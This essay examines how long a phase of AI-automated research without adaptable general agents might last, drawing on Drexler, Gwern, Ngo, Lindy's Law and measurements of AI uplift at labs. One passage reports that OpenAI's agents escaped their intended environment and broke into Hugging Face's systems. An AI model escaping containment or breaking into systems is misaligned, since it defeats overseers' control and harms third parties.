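
The essay *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief* gives a general reason for caution about feats like these. When a language model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, most people conclude that the model is more intelligent than they had thought, but they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence. Likewise, if agents take over most of a lab's work, that could be because the agents have become adaptable or because most of the work never needed adaptability. But this reasoning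 could be used to explain away any success, so it is persuasive only alongside tests like the three above.

### Why labs didn't simply hire more engineers

Around the start of 2025 Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, raised an economic objection. If a shortage of routine engineering were holding the labs back, they would have ended it by hiring, since they had enormous sums of money and the world has plenty of competent software engineers. Universities and open-source programmers were also trying out a great many small ideas for free. Ruthenis argued that the real constraints must therefore be experiment compute, which was probably already in use around the clock, and the research taste of the few senior people who decide which large bets to make. Those people can think and confer only so fast. Cheap engineering might double what a lab's researchers achieve, but it would not multiply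 it by ten.

Engineers' pay is weaker evidence than this suggests. A lab stops hiring when the next engineer would add about as much as he or she costs, including the time colleagues spend explaining and coordinating. Pay therefore helps us estimate the value of one more engineer at the going salary, but not what a lab would do with thousands of engineers who cost almost nothing. The researcher whom Ruthenis was answering estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, would cost about $400,000 a year if each worked a quarter of the time, or $8,000 a copy. A lab that won't hire a person who adds less than several hundred thousand dollars of value might keep adding copies until the next one added only $8,000. It would end up with far more engineering, though the last copies would add little.

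Copies of an AI model also bring fewer of the problems that slow large teams. A lab trains the model once and can then run as many copies as it likes, starting a thousand on Monday and stopping them on Tuesday. More important, AI can work faster than anyone a lab could hire. When each repair to a training run depends on the result of the last one, adding a second engineer won't halve the time the work takes, but replacing the first with one who is ten times as fast can cut it to a tenth, apart from the time the computers take.

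A third participant defended Ruthenis with a calculation about chips. If a lab spent as much on computing power for experiments as on running the fifty copies, each copy would have roughly one high-end chip to itself. It is far from obvious that fifty unreliable researchers with one chip each would discover more than a few excellent ones sharing tens of thousands. The reply was that labs would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on the copies, and possibly far more. That makes the cost of the copies look small, but it also means that computing power for experiments would be the larger expense.

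Labs' actions since then suggest that they wanted more routine labour than they had paid for. The lab employee at the Georgetown workshop who used AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments did work that the company could have hired people to do, but apparently hadn't. But the AI Futures Project's estimate for 2026, that AI roughly doubles engineers' coding work, is still well within the limit Ruthenis set.

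The hiring argument also applies only to organisations that can hire. Byrnes thinks the research that leads to the next paradigm is being done by people who experiment with small models and post the results online, most of them without a staff of engineers. In early 2025, openly available models were only a few months behind the best commercial ones, so these researchers can use agents too. A graduate student with an unusual theory of learning may gain more from agents than a company that already employs a thousand programmers. If Byrnes is right about where the next paradigm will come from, automated engineering could matter more outside the leading labs than inside them.

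### Money, talent and chips

Some people argue that the success of language models has delayed general AI. Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had probably set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years. He said it had led the top labs to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement it started around language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the phrase "the hardware lottery" for a related problem, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software. Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer requires. A method built on a different operation would run slowly on them and look worse than it is.

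Routine automation could strengthen this pull even while it helps everyone. Suppose agents make standard language-model experiments ten times faster but unorthodox ones only three times faster, because the agents have seen much more code for the standard kind. A researcher who used to get equal value from either would then have a strong reason to choose the standard one. Hao and colleagues report a similar effect in science more widely, where AI tools reduce the range of topics that scientists pursue. That makes the worry more plausible, although using AI as a tool in other sciences is rather different from using it to redesign AI.

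The alternatives are well funded, however. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build AI that learns entirely from its own experience. AMI Labs, the startup of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also raised over $1 billion. It works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. World Labs, which also works on world models, has raised $1 billion. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes how LeCun drew a crowd to a talk in which he said that language models are not the future of AI.

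These are large sums for companies with few products, but small for the field. Byrnes believes the AI companies spend billions of dollars a year just to commission specialised training data, which would be about as much as investors have put into these three startups.

The leading labs are hedging too. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer there was roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing, so his company has a reason to look for them.

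The boom has also paid for things that any new paradigm could use. One of Byrnes's critics estimated in 2025 that a human brain's lifetime computation, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 to buy, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At such prices, a small group can afford to test a learning method at human scale many times. Lower prices help only methods that run well on existing chips, so they don't fully answer Hooker's point.

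The alternatives, such as world models, also involve a good deal of routine work. The head of one startup told Transformer that general-purpose world models are about where language models were at the time of GPT-2, the small 2019 predecessor of ChatGPT's models. They need far more data, and startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads. Labs already use agents to collect, filter and test data of this sort. If world models are the way to adaptable AI, automation may speed up a good part of the remaining research.

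Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that even if scaling doesn't make language models adaptable, one that was good enough at research might invent a way for AI to keep learning. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks moving beyond the current paradigm will be too hard for language models.

### How long do paradigms last?

Scott Alexander takes on the whole line of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, written in 2026. He is willing to suppose that language models will never become AGI. It still doesn't follow, he argues, that AGI is far away, because a new paradigm might arrive quite soon. To estimate how soon, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. For a paradigm that is *a* years old, the rule gives

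chance that it lasts at least *t* more years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The transformer, introduced in 2017, was nine years old in 2026. Its chance of lasting three more years is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something equally revolutionary arrives by then. That chance reaches 50% after nine years. Deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, was sixteen years old, so the chance of another advance that size reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires another change this big should allow a 25% chance that it comes in the next three to five years.

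The formula assumes that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life, so the fraction *f* of its lifespan that has passed is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its total lifespan is its current age *a* divided by *f*. This is more than *a* + *t* years whenever *f* is less than *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*), so the probability that the paradigm lasts more than *t* further years is also *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*). The paradigm's age is the only fact about AI that goes into the formula.

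We can roughly check the rule against Alexander's own list of landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. In 1976, when multi-layer networks were nine years old, the rule would have given even odds of a successor by 1985, but the next landmark came in 2010. The rule allowed a 21% chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it does show that the rule's predictions are imprecise. We can also ignore the transformer's age and use only the average rate. Four landmarks in about 75 years is one every 19 years, and if they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is about 15%.

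A more serious problem is that the rule is based on years, when discoveries presumably depend on how hard people look. We can apply the same formula to accumulated research effort instead. If the effort going into new paradigms has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the chance of a replacement within three years rises from 25% to about 47%. If the effort has shrunk by 10% a year because language models have drawn people away, the chance falls to about 15%. These growth rates are invented, and reliable figures would be hard to get. But whether effort has grown or shrunk matters more than anything in the original calculation, and Chollet's complaint raises the same question.

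Alexander regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. The number of AI researchers has risen at an unprecedented pace, and he expects growth in research effort to speed up again when AI systems begin to contribute. A sceptic like Benson-Tilsen would say that this argument assumes what is in dispute, since the additional work on language models does not go towards developing their replacement.

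The next paradigm may also not be the one that produces general agents. If it had an even chance of being the right one, Alexander's 25% would become 12.5%. A reader who replied on Astral Codex Ten, citing Byrnes, argued that the right paradigm needs a design that can keep learning, and that more practice or longer prompts will not give a language model that ability.

The second argument in Alexander's essay doesn't depend on Lindy's Law. In the past, he says, new paradigms took over when the old one stopped improving with scale. While language models keep improving, the leading labs won't risk pursuing anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try out proposals they already have, and then progress will resume where it left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the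 big computers needed for that now exist.

If labs really do wait for language models to stall before they look elsewhere, automating routine research removes their reason to switch while the models keep improving, but it also makes the models stall sooner. Suppose the present paradigm has ten more years of improvement in it at the old pace. An automated lab that works twice as fast will reach the end in five, and will start looking for a replacement five years earlier. General agents would then come sooner even if the automated research contributed nothing to them, as long as one of the existing proposals was good enough. Alexander's history gives some reason to hope that one is, but it also includes a gap of forty-three years between multi-layer networks and deep learning.

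## The case that routine automation could last as a stable phase

The sceptics discussed so far think labs may be unable to build a general agent, but labs might also not need one. If specialised systems could together do all the research, and then supply whatever specialised system a customer asked for, a general agent would add little that anyone wanted to buy. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

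### Research without a researcher

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) begins by arguing that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks, so AI will gradually take over those parts too.

Drexler adds that these tasks are only loosely connected. A program that searches for better network designs doesn't need to be able to design chips or write benchmarks, and no task in the process requires competence at everything. Better tools can therefore speed up the development of even better tools without any one system improving itself. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Drexler expects much the same acceleration from a network of separate systems, none of which could build its own successor alone.

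He calls the end point comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, and one of those tasks is to develop new services. If a shipping company wanted a system to check customs forms, one service would ask the company what it needs, another would propose a design, and others would gather data, train the checker and test it. The company would receive a fixed piece of software that checks customs forms. In his account, the services could produce general agents if asked, but can work without them.

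This case depends on separating learning from competence, much as Chollet separates a learning process from the skill programs it produces. Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems brilliantly. We would call that person intelligent. Self-driving cars are an example of this separation in AI. A single car learns nothing from its journeys, but the company pools the fleet's experience, retrains the software and updates every car. Kokotajlo's proposal to train on the experience of all deployed agents works the same way.

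Pooling experience works well when many copies of an AI system meet similar situations. It helps less with a job that exists in only one place, such as running the accounts of a firm with its own odd filing system. A new employee learns that job from a few weeks of mistakes, but an AI system can't learn it from other copies because none of them are doing it.

Drexler's later essays apply the argument to present-day AI. His main example in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a researcher needs to know how a small change in each connection would affect the error. Researchers once worked out the equations by hand for every new type of network, which was slow and easy to get wrong. The software library Theano and its successors automated this work, and many more people could take up deep learning. Theano sped up the whole field even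 though it had no goals and could not learn a job. According to CSET, the centre that hosted the Georgetown workshop, some of the experts there similarly saw today's AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

Drexler is right that a lab can automate a great deal of research without a general agent. His argument is weaker on the service that develops new services. Such a service can rely on practised skill when a request resembles earlier ones, but an unfamiliar request requires fluid ability, the ability to work out what to do in a new situation. Drexler assumes that this ability will exist somewhere in the system, and argues only that it needn't be gathered into one agent. He says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means in effect the same as "general" in AGI.

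Drexler's stable phase therefore has two different stages. In 2019 he expected that human insight would be needed for some time to make fundamental innovations and to choose what an automated search should search through. In this first stage, people supply the adaptability and machines do the routine work. In the second, AI services would supply both. Together the services would learn new tasks as readily as a person, which is half of what defines a general agent, and their users would supply the other half, the goals. An employer who could order a capable replacement for any worker by the end of the week might not care that no single agent was involved. Only the first stage is a phase of unadaptable AI, and Drexler's argument does not show that it would be long.

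### Does Drexler think agents will follow?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler claims that very capable AI services will come before general agents, that progress doesn't require such agents, and that the practical incentives to build them are surprisingly weak. But he also writes that AGI will probably "be realized unless actively prevented", because many people want to build it for its own sake, and services that can build almost any AI system could build it too. He describes AGI as a possible branch off the path of research automation. Among the hardest problems he foresees is that people may deliberately release highly adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

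He therefore gives a reason to think that nobody will be forced to build general agents, but he predicts that somebody probably will. He hopes that by then the world will have superhuman security services able to contain those agents. He doesn't expect progress to be slow in the meantime, because in his model services can improve one another very fast and reach superhuman levels.

The agents he argues against are also a special kind that rewrite themselves and pursue goals of unlimited scope. A general agent in the ordinary sense might do neither. For example, an AI office manager that learned each new duty as readily as a person would be a general agent, even if its employer set its goals and could switch it off.

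Drexler has revised part of this argument. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but by 2023 a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened, though not decisively, his argument that a general agent would be far more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them.

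Drexler's recent essays still hold that unified agents are unnecessary. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* allows that they "may be developed" but compares a well-run AI project to a space programme. Some teams propose plans, officials choose among them, and other teams carry out bounded jobs within a budget. Spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands the whole project. In a footnote to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler responds to the view that today's many systems will almost inevitably collapse into one powerful agent by saying that people are working hard to prevent this and that their efforts are probably adequate. The stability of the phase would then depend on those efforts continuing.

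Another of Drexler's essays, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, gives a reason to expect the phase to be short. He argues that automation makes difficult capabilities easier to develop, so research groups should think harder about which to develop first. He would like methods for steering AI to come before autonomy. But if engineering that took years will soon take weeks, general agents also get easier to build, and any delay due only to their difficulty gets shorter.

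### Gwern and Ngo reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act will beat those that only advise. Gwern is arguing against Holden Karnofsky's earlier suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate and display the best option, and a person would decide what to do.

Gwern's reply is partly economic, since people would rather have a car that drives itself than one that gives them directions. A human who approves each step also limits the speed of the whole process, by Amdahl's law. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and later only picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

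Drexler can accept most of this. He expects competition to push people to hand tactical decisions to machines where speed matters. He thinks speed matters less in large strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and people can evaluate the advice before acting on it. He also thinks basic research needs very little human intervention, so he keeps people out of its inner loop. Gwern's argument about slow human approval is therefore rather weak against Drexler, though it is strong against Karnofsky.

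Gwern's other argument, which bears more directly on AI research, is that a system that can choose what to do next learns faster than one that must accept whatever data it gets. For example, suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. Finding that temperature to within a degree takes on the order of a hundred tests if the test temperatures are random. A system that chooses each temperature can halve the remaining range with every test, so it needs about seven. Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning, in programs that choose which examples to train on, how long to keep computing, or which network design to try next. One case is AlphaGo, whose games against itself took it from about professional strength to beyond any human.

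What Gwern calls a trivial proof also favors agents. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. These conditions matter a great deal in a lab with a fixed budget. The proof compares the best possible agent and tool, but a lab has to choose between the ones it can afford to train. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power.

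Events have supported Gwern on the narrower question. AI labs now use agents that write and run code, as well as tools that suggest code to a programmer. But nearly all of Gwern's technical examples are agents with one small job. A program that picks training images pursues a single goal in a single domain, and Drexler would call it a service. The step from these examples to a general agent assumes that widening an agent's job keeps improving its performance. A system that picks the images might do better if it also designed the network, and better again if it decided which experiments to run. Several specialists working together might also do just as well, and the essay gives no evidence that they wouldn't.

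The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks Drexler underestimates how far AI services will converge on something that resembles one goal-directed agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo broadly agrees that services will become superhuman in many ways before any single superhuman AI exists. But he thinks Drexler's account may describe the later and more dangerous period badly, even if it describes the early period well.

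The spread of general-purpose language models supports Ngo's claim about convergence, since labs found it cheaper to train one large model for many jobs than a separate model for each. It gives less support to his claim about goals, because a thousand copies of a model can each do a bounded task and stop, with no common aim beyond the instructions each received. To make them a single agent, someone would have to give them lasting memory and a goal that persists across tasks. Ngo's conclusion follows if companies will want that, as a firm might if it hoped to hand a whole department to AI.

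A general agent might be built even without commercial demand. Another early reader of Drexler's report pointed out that people might use the services to build one as soon as they could, and that anyone who hoped to gain power by being first would have a compelling reason to do so. Drexler's argument about weak incentives concerns most buyers, but one determined builder would be enough to end the phase of routine automation.

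### Income from AI that doesn't adapt

AI that never contributes to research can still shorten the phase by earning money. Customers may pay for a coding agent even if it forgets everything between sessions. The agent's maker can spend the income on chips, and can borrow or raise more money because investors expect the income to grow. With more chips, it can train larger models and test more ideas. General agents would then arrive sooner if adaptability improves with scale, or if a good idea has gone untested for lack of computing power.

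Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* suggests that this loop could be large. If most of AI's economic value comes from ordinary work across the economy, labs can earn far more from automating that work than from selling research tools. The loop would operate even in a lab whose scientists did not use AI.

Several things limit how quickly income from AI services can fund more research. New data centres take time to build, so money earned this year buys computing power later. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, and a lab that sells its services cheaply may spend most of its income on serving customers. An AI system that needs costly preparation for every new trade will also spread slowly, which limits what it earns.

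Companies also have a commercial incentive to overcome that last obstacle. A company whose agent could learn any firm's procedures in a week would save the cost of preparing a new version for each customer, and could sell to firms too small to be worth serving now. This incentive seems stronger than Drexler allows. He could reply that a service for customising models would bring in the same money. That would be true only if the service could prepare a model for a small firm from a handful of examples, and building such a service would already require solving much of the problem of adaptability.

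### How long could it last?

How long the phase lasts depends on how far away general agents are and on how the pace of research changes. The figures below are invented and assume that general agents would be eight years away at the pace before AI began to help.

| What automation does to the pace | Years until general agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing that helps with general agents | 8 |
| Doubles it, with half the distance impossible to speed up | 6 |
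| Doubles it once | 4 |
| Doubles it at once, then doubles it again every year | about 1.9 |

A constant doubling simply halves the wait. When the pace itself keeps doubling, the progress made after *T* years, measured in years at the old pace, is

progress = 2 × (2^*T* − 1) ÷ ln 2

The first year brings about 2.9 years of progress at the old rate, which leaves 5.1. During the second year the pace climbs from four times the old rate towards eight, so the rest takes about eleven more months. The whole phase would last just under two years.

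In the six-year case, four of the eight years of work cannot be sped up, and the other four are shortened to two. Some work may be impossible to speed up. If a general agent has to keep learning over three months on the job, testing whether a new design can do this takes about three months. The six-year figure also assumes that the two halves happen one after the other. If they could run at the same time, the wait would be four years, and speeding up the faster half further could not shorten it.

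*Lossy self-improvement*, by Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, gives a reason to doubt the shortest figure. Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that as a lab puts more agents and computing power on a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated. That would make a modest, steady speed-up more likely than one that keeps doubling.

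Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a doubt closer to the eight-year case, arguing that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence across all domains. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A lab that automated the pursuit of test scores could raise them very quickly without bringing general agents any closer.

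### Slowing down on purpose

These durations assume that nobody deliberately slows the research. By the second half of 2026, people at the leading labs were openly discussing a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused some of its work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned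 sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has, because METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in a year.

The two conditions determine when the threshold is met and do not themselves halt any training. They also concern the speed of progress, which is a poor guide to adaptability. Anthropic could meet the threshold with models that learn on the job no better than before, while a lab that discovered how to make models learn on the job would not meet it if it kept progressing at its ordinary pace.

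In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post titled "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

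The breach casts some doubt on Drexler's expectation that basic AI research would need little oversight because its results need not touch the outside world directly. But the pause had limited power to slow progress, since it covered only parts of the company's frontier work. A pause in training the strongest models need not stop staff from using older ones to write code or study past results, and it doesn't bind other companies.

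A mandatory waiting period could also slow progress. If every frontier lab had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, the delay would interrupt the feedback loop at the point where a new model starts to speed up research. People and earlier models could still continue the same research, and labs could still sell their existing models and buy chips with the proceeds.

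The wait matters more the faster new generations arrive. If four generations separate present systems from general agents, the waits add eight to twelve months at most, and less in practice because the older models stay in use during each wait. But if automation let a lab produce a much stronger model every month, the rule would limit it to four to six a year. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as "much stronger", since a lab might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

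A lab has little reason to adopt such a rule alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that all of them slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do, because it gains ground if they slow down and avoids losing ground if they don't.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 responds to this problem. Its 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for a joint slowdown don't yet exist. The Decoder's *Frontier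 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It would not slow development now, but if governments built the tools, they could later slow every lab at once, which no company policy can do.

Governments can already delay the release of an AI model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities resembled those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. Such a delay cuts off customers and therefore income, which slows the lab's chip purchases. But the lab can still use the model for its own research unless the delay also covers internal use.

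## How much AI has already sped up AI research

How long a period of unadaptable AI lasts depends heavily on how much that AI speeds up the labs. By late 2026, several groups had tried to measure this speedup. Some estimated labour uplift, and others estimated overall acceleration, which can be much smaller.

### Code and staff estimates

The largest published figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

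Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since solving a problem in 20 lines is better than solving it in 200. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to make them.

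In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much useful work they get done. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic was equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up in exchange for technical staff who all did four hours' work in every hour, whether coding, thinking or in meetings. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, considers an uplift that large very unlikely.

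METR, the evaluation nonprofit, had already criticised Anthropic's use of such polls in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its criticisms included the number of people surveyed, the coarse questions and how they were framed, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers from people about their own productivity.

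METR's own survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers produced smaller numbers. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how value was measured, and their speed by 3. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value. An engineer who makes three charts in the time she used to spend on one is working three times as fast, but if nobody needs the other two, she is producing hardly any more value. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and predicted that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

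### The developer trial

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on issues in software projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each issue, so the developers couldn't save it for the easy ones and make it look more helpful than it was. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

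The evidence that developers overestimated their speed-up is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. One end of the confidence interval for the slowdown is close to zero, but the whole interval is far from the speed-up that the developers reported (METR, 2025). METR also expects the overestimate to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown.

The trial allows a rough correction to Anthropic's poll. If the company's researchers overestimated how much AI helped them by the same proportion as the developers did, their reported fourfold gain would really be a little under threefold. Their actual bias could easily be larger or smaller. Inexperience with AI explains part of the trial's result, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it.

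The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers were using models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a later METR study, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR (2026) regards its estimate from that study as a likely lower bound on the true effect. The study may also have missed the heaviest users of AI. Randomised trials are the best way to measure uplift, but they will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

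### From lines of code to labour uplift

Without a usable trial, researchers have to get what they can from data that the labs already collect. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to convert the eightfold rise in code into a labour uplift. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His simplest model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^½, or about 2.8.

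This formula assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree. We might expect the answer to change a lot if code were a much better or worse substitute, but Kwa found that it hardly moves:

| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up needed to get 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
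| Very well | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold increase in code could come from a very large speed-up in coding or a much smaller one, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and discussion, researchers with fast coding tools soon have all the code they can use and turn to other work. They would produce eight times as much only if the tools were extraordinarily fast, and such tools would also free a lot of their time. If code is a very good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount.

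The answer is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa kept fixed for simplicity, though he said he was quite unsure of it. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, than with code that controls a large training run. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, the ten developers for whom METR could make the comparison added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per issue when they could use AI. If the ratio at Anthropic is about 1.8, an eightfold rise in code shrinks to a 4.4-fold rise after adjusting for the extra lines, and the uplift is close to 2. Researchers may also write code because they enjoy working with the tools, or build things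 of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning, writing or interpreting results, which is a large omission. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula gives 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone. This is well below the fourfold gain that staff reported, but still a large change for a company in about eighteen months.

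Even so, Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. That is consistent with Kwa's estimate, since progress depends on computing power as well as labour. He uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in research equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of 3.5.

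### Discoveries and pretraining loss

All these estimates depend on Anthropic's own staff or code. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush instead used public records in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*. They examined discoveries over time in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate.

This design doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity, and new algorithms are close to what AI labs work on. But public records leave out what labs keep secret, such as their latest training methods. A rise in discoveries could also come from more people looking for them, and a minor software flaw is hard to compare with a famous theorem. The study also came three months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it covers an earlier stage of AI's work in mathematics.

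In "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post from November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

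The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. Cotra and colleagues point out that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each reduction in loss normally needs a larger increase in computing power than the last.

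But a sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean AI progress sped up sevenfold, because pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The earlier line is therefore flat during a period when OpenAI's models were improving a great deal by other means, so any later progress in pretraining looks dramatic by comparison.

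Another explanation for the break hardly involves AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas to one model, then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. If so, the loss should stop falling so fast once the backlog runs out. The loss data don't rule this out, because they measure only how good the models were, not who or what improved them.

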